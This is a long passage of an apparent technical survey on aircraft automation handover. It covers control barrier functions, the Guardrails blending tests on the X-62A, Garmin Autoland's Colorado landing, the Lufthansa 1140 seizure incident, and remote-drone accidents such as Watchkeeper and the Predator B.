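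Runtime assurance partly avoids the need to predict what a trained network will do. Engineers write the monitor and the recovery manoeuvre as ordinary, inspectable software, then show that the two keep the aircraft within its limits whatever the network commands. Hobbs and Li consider this the most likely near-term route to certifying controllers that use trained networks, though Auto GCAS itself contains no machine learning.

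The guarantee covers only the limits that engineers have specified. A network that keeps its aircraft above a minimum altitude can still fly it into another aircraft or let it run out of fuel.

A monitor can intervene by *switching*, as Auto GCAS does. It leaves the main controller alone until the aircraft reaches a limit, then replaces all of that controller's commands with those of a backup. Switching is comparatively easy to analyse because only one controller is flying at any moment. However, the change is abrupt, and the aircraft cannot stay close to a limit for long without triggering the backup.

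With *blending*, the monitor gradually adjusts commands as the aircraft approaches the limit. The pilot or network keeps partial control, and the aircraft can fly along the edge of its permitted region. The monitor needs a rule for how much to intervene at each distance from the limit.

### The control barrier condition

One such rule uses a *control barrier function*. This is a number, *h(x)*, that engineers calculate from the aircraft's state *x*, meaning its position, speed, attitude and so on. They choose it so that the aircraft is safe whenever *h(x)* is zero or more. The rule limits how fast that number may fall:

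*dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)*

Here *dh/dt* is the rate at which *h* changes, and *α* is a positive constant. The condition allows *h* to fall quickly when it is large, far from the limit, but more slowly as it nears zero, and not at all at zero. An aircraft that starts safe and always obeys the condition therefore stays safe.

Take a floor of 5,000 feet, so that *h* is the altitude minus 5,000, and let *α* be 0.1 per second:

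| Altitude (feet) | *h* (feet) | Fastest permitted descent (feet per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 6,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 5,200 | 200 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

At 6,000 feet, the software allows a pilot's request to descend at 60 feet per second. At 5,200 feet, it reduces the same request to 20 feet per second. If the aircraft always descends as fast as the rule permits, its height above the floor halves about every seven seconds and never reaches zero.

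*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) uses the condition as a *safety filter*. At each moment, the filter considers only commands that satisfy the condition and selects the one closest to the command requested, so a request that is already safe passes through unchanged.

The example with the floor leaves out a good deal. It treats the rate of descent as something the pilot can set directly, whereas a pilot moves the stick to change the force on the wings, which changes the direction of flight, which then changes the rate of descent. The condition has no direct grip on the stick. Molnar and colleagues discuss extending the barrier to deal with this. They define a second quantity, *e*, and apply the same rule to it:

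*e = dh/dt + αh*

*de/dt ≥ −αe*

For an aircraft at 6,000 feet descending at 60 feet per second, *e* is −60 + 100, or 40, so *e* may fall by no more than 4 per second. The descent alone reduces *e* by 6 per second. The aircraft must therefore slow its descent by at least 2 feet per second every second, even though the simple rule allows a descent of up to 100 feet per second. The extended rule starts levelling the aircraft off earlier because levelling off takes time.

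The simple rule can also require a harder pull-up than a real aircraft can achieve. With *α* at 0.1, an aircraft 1,000 feet above the floor and descending as fast as the rule allows needs about 0.3 g of upward acceleration to keep obeying it. With *α* at 0.5, it could be descending at 500 feet per second and would need almost 8 g on top of the 1 g that supports its weight. A designer who picks a high value so that the software interferes less with the pilot may be relying on a pull that neither the aircraft nor the pilot can manage. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that simply capping the command at what the aircraft can do loses the formal guarantee. They tested their filters only in simulation.

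### How Guardrails mixes two sets of commands

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes Guardrails, a system that handles physical limits by keeping an escape manoeuvre ready. Guardrails draws on the theory of control barrier functions but does not calculate *dh/dt*, because doing so for a detailed aircraft model would take too much computing.

Like Auto GCAS, Guardrails continually predicts what would happen if a backup manoeuvre began now. In the flight tests the backup was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, in whichever direction was shorter. The software finds the smallest safety margin, *m*, along the predicted turn, and also takes account of whether the turn would be complete by the end of the prediction. Auto GCAS waits for its margin to run out and then takes over. Guardrails uses the margin to set its share of control, *λ*:

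*command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command*

*λ = e^(−βm)*

In the second formula, *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *β* sets how sharply the backup's share of control, *λ*, grows as the margin shrinks. *λ* is close to 0 when there is plenty of margin and reaches 1, giving the backup full control, when there is none left.

Suppose that *β* is 0.01 per foot, and that the pilot is pushing forward and asking for 0.5 g while the backup would pull 2 g. With 500 feet of margin, *λ* is less than 0.01 and the pilot gets almost what she asked for. With 100 feet, *λ* is 0.37 and the mixture is about 1.05 g. That is slightly more than the 1 g needed for level flight, so the descent stops getting steeper even though she is still pushing. Singletary and colleagues prove that the mixture keeps their mathematical model of the aircraft inside its limits.

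### The flight tests

The test aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that can take its commands from experimental software. The team worked with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California and completed 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot flew all of these tests, although a neural network can also fly the X-62A. Guardrails received the pilot's pitch and roll commands, altered them if necessary and passed them on to the flight controls.

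The pilots deliberately tried to break the limits, which included *geofences*, invisible walls around forbidden airspace. Singletary and colleagues describe six tests in detail:

| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard, asking for far more than 4 g | Commands stayed within the limits, but the measured force passed them by fractions of a g |
| Floor at 18,700 feet, ceiling at 22,700 | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then to descend through the floor | The aircraft stayed between them, with a mild up-and-down motion near the limits |
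| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then rolled towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the fence and stayed there |
| Geofence and floor | Flew at both together, nose about 5 degrees down | Guardrails banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up. The pilot then overrode it, ending the test |
| Geofence, altitude and g | Attacked the fence from two directions, then pulled hard at the floor | The aircraft kept clear of both and Guardrails held the commanded pull to 4 g |
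| Geofence, floor and g | Attacked the limits repeatedly for ten minutes | Guardrails held the fence and the floor, with slight excesses of g |

The team reports success on all 14 test points, including those where the aircraft exceeded the 4 g limit. That is reasonable because the aircraft can withstand much more than 4 g, but the same overshoot would matter if something broke at 4 g. The overshoot happened because Guardrails capped the commanded force and relied on a simple model of how the aircraft would respond. A small extra margin would probably prevent it.

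The aircraft bounced near the altitude limits. When the pilot pushed down at the floor, the margin shrank and Guardrails took a larger share of control, which raised the nose. The margin then grew, Guardrails gave back some control, and the pilot's push lowered the nose again. A steeper blending rule would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot less control near the floor, so the team chose not to use one. Guardrails also began to act some way above the floor, earlier than the team wanted, so it lacked the late timing that helped make Auto GCAS acceptable.

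In some tests, the aircraft also lost speed rapidly. Guardrails' model of the aircraft left out changes in airspeed, and its limits did not include a minimum speed or a maximum angle of attack. A steep turn at constant altitude slows an aircraft unless engine power increases, so Guardrails could stay within all its limits while bringing the aircraft closer to a dangerously low speed. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on angle of attack and pitch.

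The team wanted the pilot to feel no abrupt change, and had tuned the backup turn partly on pilots' comments about how it felt. The recordings from the altitude test show the commanded force changing smoothly, with the pilot keeping some control throughout. At the geofence, however, *λ* stayed close to 1 while the pilot rolled towards the fence, so the pilot's roll commands had almost no effect for about 25 seconds. It is plausible from the recordings that the blending felt comfortable, but Singletary and colleagues did not measure this, and they publish no pilot ratings or comments from any of these tests. The lead author also runs a company that develops such safety systems, which is another reason to want the pilots' own assessments.

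### Does blending solve the handover problem?

Blending control removes some of what made earlier transfers dangerous. An unprepared pilot is never suddenly given full control, as happened on Air France 447. A pilot who turns away from the limit gets control back within seconds, while already flying the aircraft and looking where it is going. During the altitude test, Guardrails' share of control fell quickly towards zero once the pilot lowered the nose away from the ceiling.

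But the pilot still has to know who is flying, and blending makes that harder. Switching gives control to either the pilot or the software, while blending gives each a share that changes from moment to moment, so the same stick movement can have different effects. When the backup's share is 0.9, a full push on the stick does what a tenth of a push would normally do, and the backup supplies the rest of the command. A pilot who did not know about the limit could easily mistake this for a failing control system and push harder. If she then overrode the software with the stick still hard over, her whole input would take effect at once.

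A gradual takeover could also hide a fault. A conscious pilot can tell when Auto GCAS activates because the manoeuvre is violent. But if an error in the position data moved a geofence by a few miles, Guardrails might take control so smoothly that the pilot noticed only after the aircraft had begun to turn.

The flight tests could not reveal such problems because the pilots knew where the limits were and had been told to deliberately push against them. They were in much the same position as the pilots in Landman's experiment who knew a stall was coming. In a better test, the pilot would meet a limit she did not expect and afterwards report how much control she thought she had. Comparing her answers with the recorded *λ* would measure mode confusion directly.

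On present evidence, blending prevents the jolt at handover and keeps the pilot from receiving an unmanageable aircraft, but it does not provide the confirmation step. Showing *λ* on a display would be the simplest remedy, though pilots might miss it, as the crew of Asiana 214 missed the word HOLD on theirs. Another option, drawn from experiments on shared control, is a stick that stiffens as the software's share increases, which would let the pilot feel the same information.

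## Garmin Autoland and Lufthansa 1140: when the pilot may be unable to fly

Auto GCAS takes control of an F-16 based on where the aircraft is heading, which software can calculate. Other systems have to judge whether the pilot can still fly. No cockpit instrument measures that, so Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which lands small aircraft without a pilot, relies on indirect signs such as a loss of cabin pressure or a long period without pilot input. Both pilots aboard were conscious when it completed its first landing in a real emergency, in December 2025.

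On Lufthansa flight 1140 in February 2024, the only pilot in the cockpit had a seizure. The autopilot could not detect this and kept flying while he pressed on the controls.

### How Autoland detects incapacitation

A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a clearly marked button. It can also start by itself in three situations, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024). AOPA's *Hands off*, written before the system's certification, describes some of the steps that come first:

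- **Unstable flight.** Protective software nudges the controls if the aircraft banks too steeply or flies too fast or too slowly. If the pilot fights it for long enough, the autopilot levels the aircraft. If nobody turns that off, Autoland starts.
- **No pilot input.** After a set time without any input, the displays show the question "Are you alert?" If nobody touches a button, the aircraft descends to an altitude where people can breathe, and Autoland can follow.
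- **Loss of cabin pressure.** The emergency descent starts without a question. By default the aircraft turns 90 degrees left and descends to 15,000 feet, where Autoland starts.

Official descriptions differ on what starts Autoland at the end of the emergency descent. The UK Civil Aviation Authority says it starts unless someone has cancelled the descent. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, the system first checks for a response from the pilot and starts only if there is none. Under the British description, Autoland also starts when a healthy pilot chooses to let the descent continue.

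Each of these triggers is a sign that often accompanies incapacity, not a test of the pilot's health. Low cabin pressure is a useful sign because a pilot short of oxygen can become confused without noticing, and might answer a question on a display while unfit to fly. It is much less reliable once the pilots have put on oxygen masks.

Waiting for better evidence that a pilot is incapacitated can be fatal. In 2023, a Cessna Citation jet crashed in Virginia after flying on autopilot for nearly two hours with an unresponsive pilot, killing all four people aboard. AVweb's *Hypoxia Likely Cause Of Deadly Cessna Citation Crash* reports that the NTSB concluded the pilot had probably lost consciousness from lack of oxygen after an unexplained loss of cabin pressure. The autopilot could hold its course, but it could not land or descend in response to the pressure loss.

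### What Autoland controls and how to cancel it

When Autoland triggers automatically, the pilot has two minutes to cancel before it begins to fly. When someone presses the button, the delay is ten seconds or less, depending on the aircraft. Unless there is high ground nearby, Autoland then flies straight and level for 25 seconds, which gives air traffic controllers time to move other aircraft.

The software looks for a runway within 200 nautical miles, or closer if fuel is short, comparing runway length, wind, weather and terrain. It sets the transponder to the emergency code, then flies the whole approach, controlling engine power and lowering the flaps and landing gear. After touchdown it brakes the aircraft to a stop on the runway and, on many aircraft, shuts down the engines.

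Autoland has no information about other air traffic and does not follow controllers' instructions. It does not respond to the aircraft's collision warnings, and it will not abandon a landing even if something is blocking the runway. Older versions may choose a closed runway. On the King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, it does not switch on the heating that keeps ice off the propellers, as King Air Magazine noted in 2023.

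When Autoland takes over, the cockpit displays also change to a layout that Garmin designed for passengers, with help from dozens of employees who were not pilots. It removes the engine gauges and leaves altitude, speed, attitude, a map and the time to landing. The instructions include keeping hands and feet away from the controls, according to Plane & Pilot's *The Garmin Autoland Activation Sequence*. The layout is sensible for a frightened passenger, but it deprives a conscious pilot of information needed to supervise the flight.

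A pilot can cancel Autoland at any time by pressing the red disconnect button on the control yoke or the autopilot button on the panel. The display then explains how to restart it, in case a passenger cancelled it by accident. The Civil Aviation Authority's description includes no check that the person cancelling is fit to fly. A confused pilot could therefore take control from Autoland while it was flying safely, although the automatic triggers might eventually restart it.

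### The King Air over Colorado

On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, at about 1:43 p.m. with two pilots and no passengers. It lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the emergency descent and Autoland engaged automatically, according to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. The pilots left the system on. It selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed there at about 2:20 p.m. Nobody needed medical treatment.

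The fullest account is AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). The operator told AIN that the crew had been in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. It also cited the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the emergency systems. The crew could not, for example, choose the airport and still have the system descend and land automatically. They decided to monitor Autoland and take over if it malfunctioned.

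The pilots could presumably have cancelled Autoland and used the ordinary autopilot, but they would then have had to choose an airport and set up an approach while wearing oxygen masks and looking for the cause of the pressure loss. Leaving a working system on was defensible, but the public explanation for that choice comes from the operator. The FAA opened an investigation.

Meanwhile, the aircraft was broadcasting a synthetic voice message that included the words "pilot incapacitation". Garmin had programmed Autoland to use this phrase whatever the trigger. The software had detected low cabin pressure, but people listening heard that a pilot was unable to fly. Early news reports repeated this, and the operator had to correct them.

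The tower controller told another pilot that the King Air had no working radio, but Ryan Barstad, a pilot in the area, had heard someone on the emergency frequency report a loss of cabin pressure, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask. Autoland's push-to-talk control transmits on that frequency, which may explain why the tower heard only the synthetic voice. The controller cleared the King Air to land on any runway and closed the airport to other traffic.

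The handover from software to pilots never took place, but this flight lacked the same step as many failed handovers, because nobody outside the aircraft could confirm who was in charge of it. A more accurate message would have said that Autoland was flying and that the pilots' condition was unknown. Controllers could still have prepared for a medical emergency, as the Civil Aviation Authority advises, while recognizing that someone aboard might be able to answer questions.

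Some King Air pilots doubted that the landing counted as a rescue. One contributor to King Air Magazine's *He Says, She Says* asked whether it was "a real save". The contributor had long called Autoland a "solution looking for a problem", but accepted that it makes flying safer. The crew were conscious and had oxygen, so they would probably have landed safely without Autoland. The flight is better evidence that the system can fly a real approach in bad weather than that it saved two lives.

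### A system certified for a pilot who cannot fly

Garmin and the FAA had not planned for this use. The Air Current reports that the safety case for certifying Autoland assumed the crew were incapacitated. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, called that a "post-catastrophic" event, because a flight that loses its only pilot is unlikely to end well. Even a moderately reliable landing system is a great improvement in that situation.

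This reasoning let Garmin certify Autoland to a lower standard of reliability than airliners' automatic landing systems, making it affordable for small aircraft. Airliner systems have two or three redundant autopilots, use precise radio signals from the ground and require specially trained crews. Autoland uses satellite navigation and can land at many more airports.

The argument is weaker when a capable pilot is aboard, because Autoland must then be compared with a landing by that pilot. Straub told The Air Current that Garmin was learning from the Colorado flight, and the company is reconsidering some of its assumptions. The event was foreseeable, since an AOPA article published before certification had suggested that a pilot low on fuel in bad weather might reasonably use Autoland, although Garmin did not want it used routinely.

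### Lufthansa 1140

Lufthansa 1140 was an Airbus A321 flying from Frankfurt to Seville with 205 people aboard. The account below comes from the Spanish Civil Aviation Accident and Incident Investigation Commission's *Incident occurred on 17 February 2024 to aircraft Airbus A321, registration D-AISO* (2024). During the cruise, the captain went to the lavatory and left the co-pilot, who seemed alert and well, in the cockpit. The co-pilot had a seizure 36 seconds after the door closed.

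| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:31:30 | Captain leaves the cockpit |
| 10:32:06 | Co-pilot's seizure begins |
| 10:32:15 | He accidentally switches off one of the seven flight control computers |
| 10:32:19 | He suddenly presses hard on the right rudder pedal |
| 10:34:11 | Autopilot makes a planned turn |
| 10:34:51 | Controller begins three calls, and nobody answers |
| 10:39:27 | Captain starts trying to open the door |
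| 10:41:52 | Captain enters the emergency door code |
| 10:42:04 | Co-pilot opens the door from inside, and the captain enters |

The aircraft flew for about ten minutes with nobody supervising it. The push on the pedal rolled it 5 degrees and turned it 2 degrees, and the autopilot corrected both. The captain found the co-pilot pale, sweating and moving strangely, so he took control and landed in Madrid about 20 minutes later.

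The autopilot came close to disconnecting. On this aircraft, pushing a rudder pedal more than 10 degrees from its trimmed position disconnects the autopilot. This takes 450 to 500 newtons when the autopilot is on. The co-pilot's push reached 488 newtons, roughly the weight of 50 kilograms. Because the autopilot stayed on, the pedal presumably stopped just short of 10 degrees. On this family of Airbus aircraft, a strong push on the sidestick or a press of its red button also disconnects the autopilot.

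The Commission searched European records from 2019 to October 2024 for similar cases. Among 287 reports of incapacitation, it found three in which a pilot suddenly became incapacitated and moved the controls involuntarily. The autopilot disconnected in two of them. Each time, the other pilot was in the cockpit and took over immediately. Including flight 1140, the autopilot stayed on in two of the four cases. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the danger is real.

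If the autopilot had disconnected on flight 1140, the captain might not have reached the controls for nearly ten minutes. Air France 447 fell from cruising altitude into the sea in less than half that time. The Commission therefore counted the autopilot as a barrier against an accident, although nobody had certified it for that purpose.

Flight 1140 complicates the lesson from Nagoya that an autopilot should disconnect when a pilot pushes hard on the controls. During a seizure, that rule would give control to someone who does not know what he is doing. Involuntary inputs, like accidental knocks, are therefore a reason to require a good deal of force before the autopilot disconnects.

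### Detecting a pilot who cannot answer

In a cockpit with two pilots, each can watch the other. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, recommends a "two communications" rule, under which a crew member is considered possibly incapacitated after failing to respond properly to two spoken messages. One such failure is enough if the aircraft has also departed significantly from its normal path or procedure.

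Autoland's "Are you alert?" message is a simpler version of the same check, and the co-pilot's behaviour on flight 1140 suggests how it could fail. During the seizure he pressed buttons and turned a knob without meaning to. A system that counted any input as a sign of health could have restarted its timer in response. Ten minutes later he was plainly unfit to fly but was able to open the cockpit door, so he might also have been able to touch a button on a display.

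A better check would require a response that shows understanding, such as reading back a number. But it would also take up time in an emergency and reject more healthy pilots who were busy or had misheard. Designers of any such test have to balance the risk of rejecting a healthy pilot against the risk of accepting an incapacitated one.

Medical examinations cannot solve the problem either. The medical service of Spain's aviation safety agency told the investigators that an examiner could have detected the co-pilot's condition only if it had already caused symptoms. A European study cited by the Commission estimated that 10,000 airline pilots, each flying 500 hours a year, would together have about one seizure in flight every four years.

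Lufthansa had once required a cabin crew member to enter the cockpit whenever a pilot left it. European regulators recommended this in 2015, after a Germanwings co-pilot locked out his captain and deliberately crashed the aircraft. In 2016 they told airlines to assess the risk themselves instead, and Lufthansa later dropped the requirement after deciding that it did not improve safety. Some airlines had argued that bringing another person into the cockpit created a greater security risk than it removed.

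The Commission thought flight 1140 showed the benefit of having a second person in the cockpit. A cabin crew member could not have flown the A321, but would have noticed the seizure and opened the door for the captain. The Commission recommended that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) tell airlines about the event so they could reassess the risk.

### The cost of each mistake

Designers of a system such as Autoland must decide how strong the evidence that a pilot cannot fly should be before the software takes control. If the system acts on weak evidence, it will sometimes take control from a capable pilot, but if it waits for strong evidence, it will sometimes leave control with a pilot who cannot fly. A system that disconnects too easily may also return control to such a pilot.

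| | Software has control | Pilot has control |
|---|---|---|
| **Pilot can fly** | Unnecessary emergency. On the King Air, a false report of incapacitation, a closed airport and a landing by a system with a lower certified reliability than an airliner's | Normal flight |
| **Pilot cannot fly** | Probable rescue, with some risk that the automatic landing fails | Probable crash unless another pilot takes over |

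The comparison can be made more exact. Let *i* be the probability that the pilot is incapacitated, *f* the probability that an automatic landing ends in a crash, and *a* the probability that a capable pilot would crash in the same conditions. If an incapacitated pilot would certainly crash, the software reduces the risk by taking control when:

*f < i + (1 − i) × a*

Suppose that the automatic landing fails once in 100 attempts and that a capable pilot would crash once in 1,000. Because an incapacitated pilot would almost certainly crash, the software should take control if the chance of incapacity is more than about 0.9 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why Garmin could reasonably let Autoland start on weak evidence.

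For pilots who know they are fit to fly, *i* is zero. With the same figures, leaving Autoland on would make a crash ten times as likely as flying manually. The King Air crew's decision made sense only if the ice, mountains and unexplained pressure loss had made flying manually much riskier than usual, or if their monitoring made Autoland much safer. Both are plausible. The calculation also supports giving pilots time to cancel, since a healthy pilot can then easily correct a mistaken activation.

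Pilots are rarely incapacitated, so false activations matter more. The Commission cites an FAA study that found 0.045 incapacitations per 100,000 flight hours among US airline pilots in the 1990s, or about one every 2.2 million hours. If false activations occurred only once every million hours, they would still outnumber genuine ones by about two to one. Many private pilots fly alone and face less strict medical checks, so the rate for Autoland aircraft could be quite different. But an activation alone is not strong evidence that the pilot is incapacitated.

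There is too little experience to measure either rate. Garmin (2026) announced on 14 October that more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, up from about 1,700 at the time of the Colorado landing. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that nearly 250 of them were retrofitted with it. The system is now available on more than 15 models, including the first twin-engine jets to have it.

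Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counts only one recorded activation in a real emergency, the one in Colorado. Garmin described that flight to FlightGlobal as the first emergency use "from start-to-finish", so other pilots may have cancelled activations partway through. If each of the 2,500 aircraft flies 200 hours a year, then at the airline rate one pilot across the fleet would be incapacitated about every four years. The lack of a recorded rescue of an incapacitated pilot is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence of how well Autoland would perform.

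### One pilot flying while the other sleeps

Flight 1140 had one pilot in the cockpit for about ten minutes. Aircraft manufacturers have explored routinely leaving one pilot there for hours at a time. Long-haul flights now carry extra pilots so that two can stay at the controls while others rest. Under *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, so the airline would need fewer pilots.

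EASA commissioned a group of research organisations led by NLR to study this idea. The group compared the risks with those of today's two-pilot operations, and considered what might happen if the pilot at the controls became incapacitated, tired or bored, or made a mistake that nobody else was there to catch. Waking the other pilot would not restore a full crew at once, because people who wake suddenly are often slow and confused for some minutes, an effect called *sleep inertia*. The pilot would also have to learn what had happened during the rest.

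The study concluded in 2025 that there was not enough evidence that current cockpits would be as safe with one pilot at the controls as with two. This does not rule out a future cockpit that reliably detects incapacitation and keeps the aircraft safe until the resting pilot is ready. Pilots' unions had opposed the idea from the start, partly because of these risks. They also have an interest in protecting jobs, but the study supports their safety concerns.

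Flight 1140 gives some idea of the delay. The captain was awake and standing outside the cockpit door, but needed more than two and a half minutes to get in after his first attempt. If the pilot were asleep, someone or something would first have to raise the alarm. In *Single Pilot Operations?*, Malta's accident investigators (BAAI) also treated the flight as a warning about leaving one pilot alone.

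Replacing a pilot with software also removes someone who fixes problems before they become accidents. Amy Pritchett, who heads the aerospace engineering department at Penn State University, made this point in a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026). She said that roughly 20 per cent of normal airline flights have a technical malfunction, and that pilots usually deal with it without fuss. Accident statistics count pilots' failures but not these successes, so they can overstate the risk pilots pose.

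### Authority without responsibility

Pritchett also distinguished authority, the power to control the aircraft, from responsibility, the duty to answer for what happens to it. A pilot can give authority to software and take it back, but under the US rule Part 91.3, the pilot in command remains responsible for the safety of the flight, however much of it the software controls.

In the King Air, Autoland had the authority to choose an airport, a route and a runway. The captain would still have been responsible for failing to intervene if it had flown towards an aircraft it could not detect. Yet the displays no longer showed the engine gauges, and the pilots could not correct one of Autoland's choices without cancelling Autoland altogether. AvBrief's *So Who’s Really in Charge Here?* raised the question of who commands an aircraft when a conscious crew lets Autoland fly it.

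The advantage of keeping responsibility with the pilot is that someone aboard has a legal duty to step in when the software fails. But a pilot can carry out that duty only with enough information to recognise a problem and enough time to correct it. Pritchett argued that current designs often provide neither, which was also one of Bainbridge's objections to making people monitor automation.

Pritchett wants software to explain what it is doing, detect when it is nearing its limits and ask for help. Autoland partly meets this standard because it announces its route and planned actions, but it addresses passengers and controllers more than pilots. Asking for help also works only if someone can give it. Nobody on the Citation could, and the person who could have helped on flight 1140 was locked out of the cockpit.

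The US rule also covers remote pilots. They are responsible for aircraft they cannot feel or hear, and have to judge the aircraft's condition from what a data link sends to their screens.

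## Watchkeeper and Predator B: remote crews who misread the aircraft's state

A pilot on the ground loses the view from the window and other sensory cues. In Marchbank's *The unseen hand*, Alan Hobbs, who studies human factors at NASA's Ames Research Center and San Jose State University, points out that a remote pilot may not know the aircraft has flown into turbulence or hail. The pilot also cannot smell smoke or feel the airframe shake. *Maritime autonomous surface ships* makes a similar point about ships controlled from shore, where distance makes automation even harder to monitor.

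Sound can also help a crew judge an aircraft's state. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Tekever AR5 Evolution Mk 2, G-TEKV* (2021) describes a drone flying in circles while a crew supervised it from a ground control station. The crew noticed that it had not left the circle where they expected. A pilot standing outside saw the nose drop and realised he could not hear the engines. He moved the throttles and got no response.

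Remote pilots also depend on a radio link, which can delay their commands or fail. A delay makes manual flying harder, because the pilot may still be correcting a movement the aircraft has already finished.

### What the aircraft does when the link fails

When an uncrewed aircraft loses its link, software on board typically takes over and follows a *lost-link procedure* that people prepared in advance. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes the procedure for the Predator B, a surveillance drone with a 66-foot wingspan:

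1. The aircraft turns to a preset heading and climbs at full power for 51 seconds. It skips this step if it is already near or above a preset altitude.
2. It flies to a point 2.5 nautical miles away, at the preset altitude.
3. It follows a preset route until the link returns.

The Predator B in the report could not land by itself. If the link never returned, it would run out of fuel and crash somewhere along the route, so the route's planners were also choosing where it might crash. A contractor had picked the positions from a satellite-image website, where some pictures were one to three years old. Nobody had used any other method to check that the route avoided populated areas.

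Some aircraft can attempt a landing without a link to their crew. A British Army Watchkeeper drone did so in Cyprus in 2020 after an electrical failure cut off contact, but its nosewheel steering failed and it ran off the runway.

A pilot can also hand control to the software on purpose by cutting the link, and sometimes should. On 6 August 2021, the workstation controlling a US Air Force Global Hawk froze 14 hours into a flight. The aircraft's programming would have brought it home, but the pilot left the link connected. Although the link was no longer usable for flying, it kept the aircraft from following its normal lost-link descent, so the Global Hawk arrived too high, missed the runway and crashed near its base in North Dakota. Marchbank reports that Air Force investigators concluded it would have made a normal approach if the pilot had cut the link.

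### Watchkeeper WK050

Watchkeeper lands automatically while a crew on the ground supervises. On 13 June 2018, Watchkeeper WK050 was landing at West Wales Airport near Aberporth after a test flight. The Defence Safety Authority, which investigates British military accidents, held an inquiry, and the Ministry of Defence (2019) released the report with some of the contractor's technical details removed. UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth* reprints a BBC story that quotes the inquiry's main findings.

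WK050 touched down beyond its intended landing point and veered to the right. The flight computer did not register the touchdown, so as the drone neared the end of the runway, the software aborted the landing and increased engine power to go around. The drone took off again and had reached 40 feet when the pilot cut the engine. It glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond the landing point, less than a mile from a school that was holding its sports day.

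The inquiry concluded that "the pressing of the engine cut was the cause of the accident". It also found that WK050 would have completed the go-around if the crew had done nothing, and that they could then have commanded another approach. The software had the wrong information about whether the aircraft was on the ground, but its response was still safe. The same fault might have occurred on a second landing, but the crew would have had time to discuss what to do about it.

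Some press accounts changed these findings. Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* said the drone would have completed its go-around if the crew had taken control, which is the opposite of what the inquiry concluded. The Register, in an article quoted in the forum thread *Pilot error brought down the Armies Watchkeeper*, wrote that the operators "cut the throttle" and "seemingly became confused". WK050's pilot shut down the engine, rather than closing a throttle that could be reopened, at a height that left almost no time to do anything else. The confusion was the journalist's inference, as "seemingly" indicates.

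The published findings establish what the pilot did, but not what the pilot believed. The pilot may have been reacting to a drone that had landed long and was running off the runway. Cutting the engine would have been sensible then, but the pilot did it a few seconds too late, when the drone was already flying. Or the pilot may have known the drone was climbing but not recognised the climb as a go-around. The first mistake calls for a clearer sign of whether the aircraft is on the ground, and the second for a clearer display of what the software is doing.

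Cutting the engine is a cruder override than those on the A300 and the 737 MAX. A pilot who overrides an autopilot expects to fly the aircraft afterwards, but this override left WK050 at 40 feet without power.

A designer could require confirmation before an engine cut in flight, which might have given the pilot a moment to notice the climb. But this safeguard would have relied on the flight computer, which had not registered the touchdown, so the pilot would also have had to confirm the cut while the drone was rolling towards the end of the runway.

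### Earlier Watchkeeper landings

Another Watchkeeper, WK031, crashed in 2014 after the opposite error. FlightGlobal's *Crashed Watchkeeper thought it had landed* describes how turbulence led the computer to register a touchdown while the drone was still in the air. The software pushed the nose down, as it would to slow the drone after landing, and WK031 dived into the ground. The system had reported a safe landing to the crew, who learned of the crash from a call on the control tower's radio frequency.

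If the software misses a real touchdown, the drone goes around, but if it registers a false one, the drone dives. So designers have good reason to make the software require strong evidence of a touchdown, even though this makes events like the one on WK050 more likely. Crews therefore need to know that a drone on the runway may suddenly accelerate and take off.

An earlier Watchkeeper crew had also overridden the software. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry into an Accident Involving a Watchkeeper Unmanned Aircraft (UA) WK006* (2016) examined the loss of a drone at Boscombe Down in November 2015. According to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016), WK006 automatically abandoned two landings in low cloud. After consulting the officer who had authorised the flight, the crew switched on a master override to prevent a third abort. On the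 next approach, the drone descended to 22 feet, then pitched over and hit the ground about 35 degrees nose down. The crew had more time than WK050's pilot, but still removed a protection without knowing what the software would do next.

Remote crews sometimes need to override the software. UK Defence Journal's *Royal Navy Peregrine drone saved from crashing* reports that a small helicopter drone was hovering automatically near HMS Lancaster when a computer error made it drop. An officer took manual control when it was a foot or two above the sea. A rule against intervening, which would have saved WK050, would have let the Peregrine crash.

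### The Predator B near Nogales

On 25 April 2006, transferring control of a Predator B between two consoles created a danger at Nogales, Arizona, even though the software was working. US Customs and Border Protection owned the aircraft, and employees of its manufacturer, General Atomics, flew it from an airfield at Sierra Vista.

The ground control station had two almost identical consoles. A pilot normally flew from the first while a Border Patrol agent used the second to operate the camera. Each console had a "condition lever", whose function depended on what the console was controlling:

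| Lever position | Console flying the aircraft | Console operating the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Stops the engine and turns the propeller blades edge-on to the air | Closes the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, which suited the camera but would stop the engine if control of the aircraft switched to that console.

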